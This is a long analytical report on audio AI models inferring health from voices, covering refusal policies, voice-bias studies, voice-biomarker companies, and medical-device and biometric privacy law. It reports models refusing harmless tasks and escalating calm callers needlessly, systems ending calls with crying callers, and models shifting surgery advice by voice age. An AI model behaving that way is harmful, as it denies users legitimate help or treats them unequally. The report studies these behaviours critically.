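Most of the refusals in these tests reflect choices that developers made in training. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) divides inferences about a speaker into two categories. "Ungrounded inference" covers traits that nobody could determine from the audio alone, such as race, occupation, religious beliefs, personality, intelligence and criminal history. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to infer these traits. "Sensitive trait attribution" covers traits that someone could plausibly determine from audio, such as accent or nationality. The model should hedge its answers about these, for example by saying "they sound like they have a British accent". Training raised the share of requests that the model handled correctly from 60% to 84%.

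Neither list includes health. By OpenAI's definitions, whether the model should refuse or hedge would depend on the condition and on what a recording can reveal. Hoarseness is audible, so a hedged answer would be allowed. A diagnosis of Parkinson's disease from five seconds of speech would be ungrounded, and so would a diagnosis of depression, given how poorly most detectors did on new populations. If a future model could reliably detect Parkinson's from a short question, the same request would move from the "refuse" category to the "hedge" category, so a rule meant to protect privacy would become looser as the inference became more accurate.

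OpenAI's list of ungrounded inferences omits health, which may explain why GPT-4o-Audio refused so few health questions in HearSay. The model refused nearly all questions about weight and income, which are close to two traits on the list, "appearance" and "socioeconomic status". However, it refused only 49% of questions about social class, which is also close to "socioeconomic status", so the list does not fully account for its refusals.

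Training a model to refuse also doesn't make its behaviour consistent. In *The Model Hears You* (2025), GPT-4o refused every direct request to infer gender from 43 synthetic voices. GPT-4o-audio, however, labelled the sex of most home-care patients in the study by Chen and colleagues, and in HearSay it refused about two-thirds of gender questions. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) found that small changes to a prompt could make a large difference and that the model sometimes refused harmless tasks. Some of this variation may be due to different versions of the model.

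OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), published in July, covers the voice models that became the default in ChatGPT and is less specific than the company's earlier documentation. Testers tried to make the models identify sensitive traits, but OpenAI published no score for this and no rule about health. The scored "mental health" category measures how safely a model responds on that subject, not whether it infers a condition from the voice. The card also refers users to OpenAI's Usage Policies, which apply to all its services. Such policies can restrict what customers do with a model, but they can't determine how it reacts to a voice when nobody has asked about it.

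*AURAL* (2026) trained a speech model to reason about tone of voice, using written reasoning that describes how a voice sounds. An explicit rule excluded inferences about illness, personality and social status from that reasoning. It could mention a speaker's age only when age affected the answer, for example when a child's voice called for simpler wording. This keeps a diagnosis out of the model's training text, but the model still receives the sound that might support one.

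### Systems that recognise distress and ignore it

A rule about answers can't cover an inference that the model never puts into words. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested whether a caller's voice changes what four commercial systems do. The systems were OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. In each scenario, synthetic callers spoke the same opening words in two ways:

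- A 911 dispatcher calls back after a dropped call, and the caller insists that everything is fine, either calmly or while crying.
- A bank officer checks a transfer of $8,400, and the customer approves it in a calm or a frightened voice.
- A recruiter asks for volunteers, and the person agrees sincerely or sarcastically.

The researchers ran every version five times on each system, for 120 calls in total. In 119 of them, the system did what the caller's words implied. The exception was a call in which GPT Realtime 2 did not approve a frightened customer's transfer. All four systems ended every call with the crying caller.

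The team then played the opening clips to the systems and asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. Three of the four systems answered yes far more often for the emotional version than for the neutral one. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus was right in all 40 tests, 20 of each version, for all three emotions. The fourth system, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, described both the frightened and the calm customer as frightened every time. A text model given only the words almost never detected distress or fear.

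Instructions helped in one scenario. When the researchers told the systems not to approve a transfer on the words alone if the customer sounded pressured, Gemini escalated all five frightened calls, GPT Realtime 2 and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus four each, and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash two. With a similar instruction, 19 of the 20 crying callers still got a routine goodbye, although the systems mentioned the distress more often. A milder instruction to pay attention to the customer's voice led GPT Realtime 2 to escalate three of five frightened calls and three of five calm ones, which suggests that it became more cautious in general rather than responding to the voice.

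Five human listeners confirmed that the emotions were audible. The emotions were acted and obvious, unlike the signs of most illnesses. A system that ignores loud crying when deciding what to do seems unlikely to act on a slight tremor, though a few scripted calls can't rule that out.

### Advice that changes with the voice

Other evidence suggests that a speaker's voice can affect a model's decisions. Tam and Chen (2025) turned 170 written medical cases into speech for *MedVoiceBias*, using 36 synthetic voices that varied in age, gender or emotion, and asked six audio models whether each patient needed surgery. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended it for 85.3% of cases in young voices and 73.5% in older ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended it for 25.3% and 17.9%. When the models first had to name a likely disease, the differences between male and female voices disappeared, but five of the six models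 still gave significantly different advice for young and old voices.

The paper also stresses the gap between spoken and written versions of the cases, but this is weaker evidence because speech recognition errors also change the words that a model receives. GPT-4o-mini recommended surgery for 26.5% of the written cases and 5.3% of the spoken ones. Tam and Chen also transcribed the recordings, with about 6% of the words wrong, and gave the models only the text. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's surgery recommendation rate then fell from 97.6% to 14.8%, a larger change than the sound itself caused (75.3%).

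Recognition errors could also explain part of the age gap. There were only six older voices, and their error rate was 8.9%, compared with 6.1% for the young voices. Tam and Chen also tested the written cases with the patient's profile added, which could have shown whether stating an age changes the advice. The rates were identical with and without the profile in all 12 comparisons, which may indicate an error.

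GPT-4o-mini's results show that a model's refusal to describe a speaker is weak evidence of how it behaves in other tasks. It scored 0% at naming a speaker's age, gender or emotion, probably because it refused or avoided the question. But when it had to name a disease before making a recommendation, it recommended surgery for 8.4% of cases in young voices and 5.4% in older ones.

### How both findings can hold

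Bartelds and colleagues tested whether a system takes the right action when the voice contradicts the words. Tam and Chen tested whether a model's decisions differ at all between voices. The second kind of test could detect a small effect that the first would miss.

Suppose that a model's decision depends on a score $w$ from the words plus a score $v$ from the voice, and that it says yes with probability

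$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w+v)}}$$

Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's drop from 85.3% to 73.5% corresponds to a change in $v$ of about −0.74. If the words "everything's fine" made a dispatcher system end a call 99.5% of the time, the same change would lower that to about 99.0%, and five test calls would all end routinely about 95% of the time. Medical cases are often ambiguous, so a small change in $v$ alters many decisions, but it alters few when a caller insists that nothing is wrong. The models also differed, and the commercial systems may respond less to voices than the older models did.

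A voice can also change an answer without the model having identified anything about the speaker. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested whether speech models adapt their answers to a speaker's age or gender without being told to. Most models identified gender well but didn't reliably adapt to it. Speech made answers more suited to children, whether the speaker was a child or an adult. Similarly, an assistant might give simpler or more cautious answers to people with slow, quiet voices, whether they have Parkinson's disease, are tired or are sitting far from the phone.

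Testing whether a model answers sick people differently would require comparing its answers to patients and comparable healthy people who were recorded asking the same question. None of these three studies used the voices of people with a diagnosis. Refusal training would apply to the man asking when the pharmacy closes only if someone asked the assistant what was wrong with him. It would not stop the assistant from answering him differently because of how he sounded.

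## Commercial voice tools and medical device rules

The audio models in those tests were not sold as a way to detect illness, but several companies have sold other voice software for that purpose, and clinics, schools and families have used it. Most public information about these products comes from the companies themselves, so it is better evidence of what they claimed than of how well the software worked. A company's claims about its software also largely determine whether medical device rules apply.

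### Kintsugi

Kintsugi, whose depression model Wiley and colleagues tested on pregnant participants, was founded in 2019, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kintsugi*. On 6 November 2025 its founder and chief executive, Grace Chang, presented the product to an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Her slides, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, describe software that analyses 20 seconds of speech during a telehealth visit or a call with a care manager for signs of depression and anxiety. It alerts the clinician while remaining "invisible to the patient". Dreavita, a behavioural health platform, was already using the software, although the FDA had made no decision on it.

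Chang also claimed that the software worked in any language, but Kintsugi limits the model it later released to English. Chang said Dreavita had measured a 19-fold return on its investment, but the slides don't explain how. When a committee member asked how such tools distinguish conditions with similar symptoms, Chang answered that acoustic biomarkers capture physiological differences between conditions. The released model's depression and anxiety scores were almost perfectly correlated, so this model, at least, does not separate the two.

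Kintsugi wanted authorisation through the FDA's De Novo route, which is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. Its staff had four one-hour preliminary meetings with the agency between 2022 and 2025, on subjects such as minimum accuracy and the design of the pivotal study, the main trial meant to support the application. That study compared the software with the SCID-5, a structured diagnostic interview conducted by a clinician. The interview is a better standard than a questionnaire, but the slides give no results from the study.

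Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pilot Study*, a registry entry for a smaller trial, describes such a comparison, in which participants had a video interview with a psychiatrist and the model then analysed the audio of that interview. As with the E-DAIC interviews, a good score on that audio would be weak evidence that the software works on 20 seconds of ordinary talk.

Sources disagree on whether Kintsugi ever filed its De Novo application. Chang's slides mention a pivotal study "in its FDA De Novo submission". In the closure letter published with Kintsugi's models, she wrote that the company had "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which on its own could suggest that the FDA had authorised the product. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) describes the submission as "upcoming". Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting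 AI through the FDA*, written for The Verge, reported that the company ran out of money while waiting for its final submission. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), a blog post by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, states that Kintsugi never filed.

Kintsugi closed in February 2026, about three months after the meeting. It almost certainly never filed, since no source reports a filing in those months and the company conceded in its closure letter that it may not have "reached the finish line". Neither its closure nor its years of meetings are therefore evidence of whether the FDA found the test accurate.

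### Results that a tool withholds

Kintsugi's software could also decline to give a result. In the company's published study of more than 14,000 adults, *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and Tom, 2025), the software was right about 71% of depressed people and 74% of others, and marked 20% of cases as uncertain. In her slides, Chang defended a tool that would give no result for 35% of patients. She argued that because fewer than 4% of US primary care visits include screening, a result for the other 65% would be a 15-fold improvement. That comparison assumes every clinic would use the tool in every visit.

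Withholding results also makes the remaining scores look better. The code Kintsugi released with its model excludes uncertain cases when it calculates sensitivity and specificity. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are depressed and the tool gives no result for 35% of each group. If it is right about 75% of the remaining people in each group, it flags about 49 depressed people and 146 who are not depressed. Its reported sensitivity would be 75%, although it found fewer than half of the depressed people.

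### The release

Kintsugi says it had spent $30 million, and Innolitics says $16 million of that went to regulatory work. Chang told Hart that the company spent much of the time teaching the regulator about AI, and Hart reported that federal government shutdowns caused further delay. Kintsugi then released its models, methods and research. Its model card, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, warns against diagnosis without clinical oversight, but the model's Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use and does not make that warning binding.

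Hart suggested that employers or insurers might use the model on people outside clinics. Chang replied that the organisations with the most reason to misuse it face the highest barriers to deploying it, and that underuse was the more realistic risk. She gave no evidence for this, and anyone with basic programming skills can download the model and run it on a recording. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open releases often lack the record of training and testing that regulators expect. A company would probably have to repeat much of the work to get FDA authorisation, but it could start using the model immediately without it.

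### Canary Speech and Clarigent

In June 2026, the Utah company Canary Speech announced that clinicians could switch on its Canary Ambient tool during Zoom visits (Canary Speech, 2026). It claims that the tool analyses more than 2,500 speech features in real time and detects patterns associated with depression, anxiety and neurodegenerative changes, often before symptoms are noticeable. The press release gives no accuracy figure and cites no study.

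Canary Speech (2026) describes its behavioural health model in a registry run by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. According to the entry, the software screens adults for major depressive disorder and generalised anxiety disorder from at least 40 seconds of speech. The clinician obtains the patient's consent and remains responsible for the diagnosis. Under "Regulatory Approval", the entry lists compliance with US health privacy law and certificates for security and AI management, but no FDA authorisation.

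The company also sells its technology to families. JubileeTV, a service for video calls with older relatives, uses it to produce "nondiagnostic" indicators of mood, stress, energy and cognitive function, according to HLTH's *Canary Speech, JubileeTV Partner to Embed AI Voice Biomarkers in At-Home Care* (2026). The models behind these indicators were trained on recordings with clinical labels such as Alzheimer's disease and depression.

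Clarigent Health's app Clairity assessed suicide risk among students in more than 80 schools around Cincinnati. It transcribed and analysed counselling sessions, relying on what students said, so its record is weak evidence about acoustic signs. *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* (Cincinnati Enquirer, 2025) reports that the newspaper obtained records from 65 school districts and found no data showing that the app had helped any school prevent suicide. A 2023 study had reported that the software could identify signs of poor mental health, but Clarigent funded it, and its authors included company employees and consultants.

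A juvenile court dropped the app after two years because of technical problems, and by early 2025 the company had left its office and its website was offline. This doesn't prove that the app failed to detect risk, and suicide is so rare that a single school could hardly measure an effect if there were one. But the schools used the app on children without evidence that it worked. Some researchers who spoke to the paper also doubted its accuracy for students of colour because it had learned from the language of a mostly white population.

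### Intended purpose

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for use in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Since 2016 the law has excluded software meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to any of those purposes. FDA regulations allow the agency to infer intent from a product's design and distribution as well as its maker's claims.

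The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, works similarly. It covers software that the manufacturer intends for purposes including diagnosis, monitoring, prediction and treatment of disease. It defines intended purpose by the label, instructions, promotional material and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, add that general-purpose software is not a device even when a hospital uses it, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being. The EU's Court of Justice took the same approach under earlier rules in *Brain Products* (2012), a case about a system that records brain activity. It held that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

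The same technology can therefore be regulated as a medical device for one use and not for another. Kintsugi's team found that its model could tell synthetic voices from human ones because the synthetic voices lacked the vocal signals it had learned. As Hart noted, the FDA does not oversee deepfake detection, so the company could have sold a deepfake detector without any of the steps it took for depression.

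A product can still be a medical device if its maker calls it "clinical decision support", as Canary does. US law excludes such software from the device definition only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and it does not analyse medical images or certain signals. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) advises that the more a product is a "black box" to clinicians, the more likely the FDA is to treat it as a device. During a visit, a doctor could hardly check a score based on 2,500 speech features. Canary's tool may be an unauthorised device, but the FDA has not publicly ruled on it.

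### General wellness products

The FDA revised its nonbinding guidance on wellness products, *General Wellness* (2026), on 6 January 2026. Under this guidance, the agency does not intend to check whether a low-risk product meets the device requirements if its maker intends it only for general wellness. The maker may claim that the product helps manage stress, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. The maker may mention a chronic disease only to link healthy habits with a lower risk of that disease or with living well with it.

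The revision also covers products that estimate bodily measurements from non-invasive sensors. Such a product may suggest that evaluation by a health professional could help, if it doesn't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. A product loses wellness status if its labelling, advertising, user interface or functionality refers to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds. Covington's *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, finds parts of the policy ambiguous and possibly hard to apply.

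The FDA sometimes enforces the line between wellness products and medical devices. It sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes fitness wearables, about a feature that estimates blood pressure. Reuter (2026), in *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature*, reported that the agency withdrew the letter after the company changed the feature to meet the wellness requirements.

### When an assistant remarks on a voice

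Suppose that the assistant tells the man when the pharmacy closes and adds that his voice sounds shaky and tired.

If a voice assistant that answers questions about opening hours tells a user he sounds tired, the comment is very unlikely to make it a medical device, provided its maker has said nothing about this ability. In the EU, no label, instruction or advertisement gives the assistant a medical purpose. In the US, a comment about tiredness names no disease, and answering questions about opening hours is not a medical function. The case is harder if the assistant tells him that the tremor in his voice may be Parkinson's disease. Replies are arguably part of a product's functionality, so an assistant that regularly named diseases would fall outside the FDA's wellness policy. The FDA would still have to show that the maker intended the assistant for diagnosis. One unplanned reply is poor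 evidence of that intent, and training the model to detect tremor would be much stronger evidence.

The FDA has not yet said how it would treat such an assistant. The chair opened the November 2025 meeting by saying it was "not focused on broadly available generative AI platforms" (transcript, FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2025). By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI for mental health. In September 2026, Moen (2026) still found no such device among 1,614, in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a page from a mental health app company. In August the FDA published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" of generative AI in patient care, as Reuter (2026) reported in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*.

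If the maker advertises the feature, the wording of the claim determines whether the product is a medical device, even if the model and its error rate are the same. "Notices when you sound stressed" resembles the stress claims that the FDA accepts, and the assistant could probably add that talking to a health professional may help. "Catches the early signs of depression" describes screening for a disease, which makes the product a device in both the US and the EU. The maker would then need clinical evidence and, in the US, probably the De Novo route that Kintsugi attempted. In the EU, software that informs diagnosis usually needs an assessment by an independent body, which generally makes it high-risk under the EU AI Act.

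A company's advertising may also undermine a more careful description of its tool elsewhere. Canary's registry entry leaves diagnosis to clinicians, but the Zoom app listing *Canary Speech* promotes the company's tool as supporting "early diagnosis and treatment". The EU definition of intended purpose covers a manufacturer's sales material as well as its instructions.

If a clinic trains the model further on its own patients' recordings to flag possible depression, the purpose is plainly medical. The clinic, not the company that built the general model, would normally be the manufacturer. The EU regulation allows health institutions to make devices for their own use under lighter requirements if they satisfy conditions such as showing that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. A clinic that passed the model to a separate company would lose this exemption. US rules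 exempt licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers when they alter a device solely for use in their own practice, but it is less clear how far this extends to a large hospital group.

The clinic's version would probably be the most accurate of the three on the clinic's own patients, because a little training raised scores sharply in the dementia studies. Its accuracy elsewhere would be doubtful, as the German depression classifier's was at a second hospital.

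### Whether purpose is the right test

A rule based on what software can detect would be very hard to apply to general models. Qwen2.5-Omni's hidden states could reveal dementia, although nobody built the model for that. If that ability alone made it a medical device, many ordinary speech models would be devices too. With a precise intended purpose, a regulator also knows what to test, because the purpose supplies the kind of detail that Wiley and colleagues wanted in every validation claim. At the FDA meeting, a psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot, argued that existing rules already cover the main risks of low-risk products, a view in which he had a commercial interest.

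The main objection is that the harm comes from what a person hears or what someone does with the result, whatever the maker intended. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the committee that wellness and mental health products overlap, and that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* describes many wellness chatbots as exempt from formal oversight, with unclear duties towards their users.

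Rules based on purpose can also favour companies that claim less. Innolitics, which sells regulatory advice, argues that Kintsugi might have survived if it had called its product a wellness tool or added a disclaimer. This is plausible, but such companies also faced obstacles other than regulation. Innolitics also lists Pear Therapeutics, which had three FDA-authorised products and still filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

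The FDA considers a product's interface and functionality, so a maker cannot keep wellness status by advertising stress relief while its software tells users they have depression. This answers part of the objection, but the FDA's approach does not help when the user never sees the inference. If the assistant stored "possible depression" in the man's profile and the maker used the label only to choose advertisements, the purpose would be commercial, and device law would not require anyone to check whether the label was right.

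## When a voice recording counts as biometric data

Privacy law might protect the man from a hidden "possible depression" label where medical device law does not. In Europe, the strict rules on biometric data usually apply only to a company that uses a voice to work out who is speaking, although many people believe they cover any analysis of a voice because a voice, like a fingerprint, belongs to one person. In Illinois, the rules may apply more widely, for a reason unrelated to health.

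### The European definition

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines biometric data in Article 4(14) as data that result from "specific technical processing", concern someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and "allow or confirm" that person's unique identification. Article 9(1) forbids companies to process special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Biometric data belong to these categories only when a company processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". If a company processes data that meet the Article 4(14) definition for another purpose, the stricter rules therefore do not apply to them as biometric data.

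The common belief that voice recordings are always biometric data has some official support. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national privacy regulators issue joint guidance, wrote in *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) that "voice data is inherently biometric personal data". But under the GDPR's recitals, a photograph counts as biometric data only after technical processing that allows identification, and a footnote in the same guidelines applies this reasoning to voice. The footnote fits the wording of Article 4(14) better. The European Banking Federation (2021) had objected to the "inherently biometric" sentence in the draft, citing the condition of unique identification, but the EDPB kept it.

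The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is clearer in its *Biometric data guidance* (2024), which covers the UK GDPR. If an employer recognises a worker's voice in a recording of a meeting, the recording is personal data about the worker. It isn't biometric data, because no software has processed the voice to extract identifying features. If the employer then uses software that stores a template of each participant's voice to identify who said what, the templates are biometric data. They are also special category data because their purpose is identification.

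### One recording, three uses

Suppose that the assistant's maker runs the man's question about the pharmacy through three systems.

| Use of the recording | Biometric data under Article 4(14)? | Biometric rules in Article 9? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing the question | Only if data computed along the way could identify him | No |
| Recognising the speaker | Yes | Yes |
| Estimating whether he is depressed | Only if the voice features could identify him | No |

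The vectors that a speech recogniser computes while transcribing speech might be enough to identify the speaker, and the ICO counts such data even if they exist for only a fraction of a second. The biometric rules in Article 9 still wouldn't apply, because the maker only wants the words. According to the EDPB, a company can transcribe a request simply because it needs to do so to fulfil its contract with the user. Other duties still apply, and Spain's regulator, the AEPD, published guidance on AI transcription in January and April 2026, which Inside Privacy describes as requiring clear information for the people recorded and continuing oversight. According to the AEPD's post *AI voice transcription*, the GDPR would not apply to a voice altered at the source so that nobody could identify the speaker, but it would still apply to the content of the conversation if that related to a person.

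Speaker recognition meets both tests. The assistant builds a model of the man's voice from samples and compares each new request with it. In the EDPB's view, the maker needs his explicit consent and should offer him another way to identify himself. The assistant may also have to analyse his wife's voice to tell it from his, so the EDPB recommends running the comparison only when a user asks for it. The ICO says the stricter rules apply from the moment of collection, even if the software finds no match or never attaches a name to the voice.

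A depression detector computes features of the man's voice and turns them into a score. He is logged in, so the maker doesn't need his voice to identify him, and the biometric rules in Article 9 don't apply. The score couldn't identify him either, because thousands of users might have the same one. An inferred illness may separately fall under Article 9 as data concerning health. The ICO says this depends on whether the company intends to infer health from the biometric data. The ICO's biometric guidance doesn't cover systems that classify people by their traits, which the ICO leaves to a separate document.

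The EDPB does object to this third use, but on grounds that don't depend on the voice being biometric. It advises makers of voice assistants not to analyse a voice for signs of "mental state, possible disease or circumstances of their life", because they have a general duty to collect as little data as possible. It also says that health assessment goes far beyond what users reasonably expect.

Whether a set of voice features "allows" identification is a matter of degree. Speech scientists made this point to the EDPB in ISCA SIG-SPSC's *Comments to the EDPB Guidelines 02/2021 on Virtual Voice Assistants*, explaining that speaker recognition relies on probabilistic models of how a person's voice varies. If a system wrongly matches two different voices with probability $f$, a search among $N$ stored voices produces on average

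$$f\,(N-1)$$

wrong matches when the speaker's own voice is among them. With $f$ = 0.1%, that is 0.003 in a family of four and about 1,000 among a million users. The same features might therefore single the man out at home but not among all the assistant's customers. The ICO's standard is that the data must single someone out "with accuracy", but it gives no number.

### Voiceprints in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) names voiceprints, along with fingerprints, eye scans and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a private company must give written notice and obtain a written release, and it must publish a deletion policy. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

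BIPA doesn't define a voiceprint, so the courts have had to. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation* (2022), a customer alleged that the software that took his order at a drive-through in Lombard, Illinois, measured the pitch, volume and duration of his speech and obtained customers' age, gender, accent and nationality. Judge Charles Norgle started from a dictionary definition of a voiceprint as a machine-made pattern for identifying a speaker, and from an opinion by the state's attorney general that a simple recording is not one. He held that traits such as pitch, accent or age, taken individually, are not voiceprints because they can't uniquely identify anyone. By the same reasoning, a label such as "sounds depressed" would not be a voiceprint either.

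Norgle nevertheless let the main claim go ahead. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and Carpenter had alleged that McDonald's used its system to recognise returning customers. Norgle added in a footnote that a company can violate BIPA by collecting a voiceprint that "merely could be used to identify" someone, regardless of how the company uses it. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, a federal judge in southern Illinois similarly held in *Lewis v. Maverick Transportation* that a plaintiff need not allege that the company used the data for identification.

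No court decided whether McDonald's drive-through software collected voiceprints. Jones Day's *McDonald's obtains dismissal after moving for summary judgment on BIPA claims* (2023), a law firm's account from the defence side, reports that McDonald's argued the software could recognise speech but not speakers. The two sides then agreed to drop the case.

### What a company could do with a voice

In later cases, the central question has been whether a company could use the data to identify someone. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this test to faces in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024). A man without a Facebook account sued because Meta had computed "face signatures" from photos his friends uploaded. He lost because the signatures could not identify anyone. But the court endorsed an earlier ruling that BIPA applies if a company could identify a person, even if it never does.

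Natalie Delgado, an Illinois Facebook user, sued Meta over recordings of her voice from dictated messages, voice messages and audio calls. Meta replied that these were ordinary recordings and that it had never used them to identify her. In *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Meta to disclose what technology it had for identifying people by voice, including technology it had not set up for Illinois users. In May 2026 she refused to decide the case in Meta's favour without a trial. MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) reports that she found a genuine dispute about whether Meta could identify Delgado from her recordings.

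According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (*The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*), the evidence included links between recordings and user accounts, and systems that match data to people by probability. Illston also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint requires an enrolment step, in which a user submits a sample under their name. She declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint. In July she refused to let Meta appeal immediately, saying *Zellmer* had already settled the legal standard (MLex, *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints*, 2026).

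A case against Apple involves the technology most similar to an audio language model. The plaintiffs allege that Siri's speech recogniser computes "feature vectors" from everything a user says, and that these could identify the speaker. Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026) reports that on 29 January 2026 a Cook County judge let the case proceed as a class action on behalf of Siri users in Illinois, a group Apple estimated at 2.6 to 3.9 million people. The ruling doesn't decide whether the vectors are voiceprints. If they are, Illinois would require a written release for ordinary transcription and for almost any use of an audio encoder that retains the speaker's identity.

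Damages for even one negligent violation against each of those users would total $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion. Illinois limited damages in 2024 to one recovery per person for each method of collection, and a federal appeals court held in 2026 that the limit also covers older claims, according to Mondaq's *From Timeclocks to AI Notetakers*.

### Meeting transcription and AI training

Companies that transcribe meetings often need to label who said what, which brings them closer to speaker recognition. Katelin Cruz's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) against Fireflies.ai concerns an online meeting on 18 November 2025, hosted by an Illinois organisation whose account had the software enabled. She alleges that Fireflies recorded her, analysed her vocal characteristics "to distinguish her as a unique speaker" and attributed statements to her in the transcript. Workplace Privacy Report's *AI Meeting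 Assistants and Biometric Privacy* (2026) treats the suit as a warning to organisations that use such tools without clear rules.

How the software assigns the labels probably matters a great deal. If it took names from participants' meeting accounts, it could label a transcript without measuring anyone's voice. If it grouped similar-sounding speech as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", it would distinguish people within one call but might be unable to recognise them in the next. Under the capability test, the outcome would depend on whether the measurements used to form those groups could identify Cruz.

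Otter.ai faces a similar claim. Jasper and Michael Walker sued in August 2025 (Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection* (2025)), and a year later Judge Eumi Lee let the BIPA claim in the consolidated case continue alongside wiretapping claims (MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026)). The wiretapping claims don't require a voiceprint. The plaintiffs allege that Otter recorded conversations without everyone's consent and used them to train its models (Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026)). A July 2026 suit against another note-taking company, Granola, relies on wiretapping and general privacy law instead of BIPA, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*. When the firm wrote in August, no court had ruled on the merits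 of any of these cases.

Amazon's Voice ID is a simpler case because it exists to recognise individual Alexa users, a purpose that resembles the second of the three uses in Europe. A federal judge allowed about 1.2 million people in Illinois to sue over it as a class, as Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025) describes.

Plaintiffs have also started to challenge the training of voice models. Yelovets, in *When a voice becomes data*, describes nine related suits that Illinois voice professionals filed in May 2026, alleging that companies derived voiceprints from public recordings to build AI systems. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* reports that one suit accuses Google of extracting voiceprints from thousands of hours of speech for products including Gemini Live. The allegations remain unproven, but if they succeed, developers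 of audio language models would need consent from the people whose speech they train on, even if a model learned nothing about illness.

### Texas

Texas' Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act also lists voiceprints. The state attorney general actively enforces it, according to Venable's *Biometric Data in Focus* (2026). The largest result so far is a $1.4 billion settlement with Meta in 2024, which concerned face recognition and so did not address what counts as a voiceprint. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) cites the settlement in a new case about voices.

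### What an identification test misses

The objection to these definitions is that they cover identifying a speaker but not inferring his health. Suppose a bank checks a customer's voice before discussing his account, and an advertising company scores the same call for depression. In the EU, the bank normally needs his explicit consent just to confirm that he is who he claims to be. The biometric part of Article 9 does not apply to the advertising company, even though it learns something he may not have told his family.

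The Illinois legislature was concerned about identity theft. It reasoned that people can change a Social Security number after a theft but can't change their biometrics. A depression score doesn't help anyone impersonate a customer, so a law against identity theft has little reason to cover it. Escajedo uses the term "biometría no singularizante" for biometrics that don't single a person out. The ICO has warned organisations about the risks of emotion analysis, and Shoosmiths' *Biometrics and Emotion Analysis* applies that warning to voice biomarkers. Some newer laws loosen the link to identification. The EU AI Act's definition of biometric data doesn't require that the data can identify someone, and Washington State's health privacy law counts voice recordings as biometric data if someone could extract an identifying template from them.

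Health inference rarely happens without data that could identify the speaker. One of the depression models that Yeh and colleagues trained could also recognise the speakers, and Qwen2-Audio's encoder was trained in speaker recognition. A company that runs such a model usually also has the user's name, phone number and payment details, so it hardly matters to the user whether the company identifies him by his voice or his login.

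This reply is much stronger in Illinois than in Europe. Under the ICO's reading, account details don't count towards unique identification, because the voice data alone must identify the person. Vectors from an encoder might be enough to do that, which would make them biometric data under Article 4(14), but the stricter rules would still not apply because the company's purpose isn't identification. In Illinois the purpose matters less, and Illston treated account links as relevant evidence. A man in Chicago who asked an audio language model about a pharmacy could therefore have an arguable claim if the maker never obtained a written release, whether or not the model inferred anything about his health.

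The protection would also depend on how the maker built the detector. Slow speech and long pauses are among the more consistent signs of depression, but neither can identify anyone. A detector that measured only these would probably collect no voiceprint under *Carpenter*, and one that used only the transcript would have no voice data to analyse. A detector built on a large encoder might require consent in Illinois, even if it were less accurate than either of the others.

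## When an inferred illness counts as health data in Europe

Article 9 of the GDPR may still apply to a depression detector that Europe's biometric rules don't cover, because it also protects data concerning health. That category depends on whether the data reveal something about a person's health, and the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "reveal" broadly. None of the Court's leading rulings concerns a voice or an AI model's guess, so applying them to an audio language model requires some argument.

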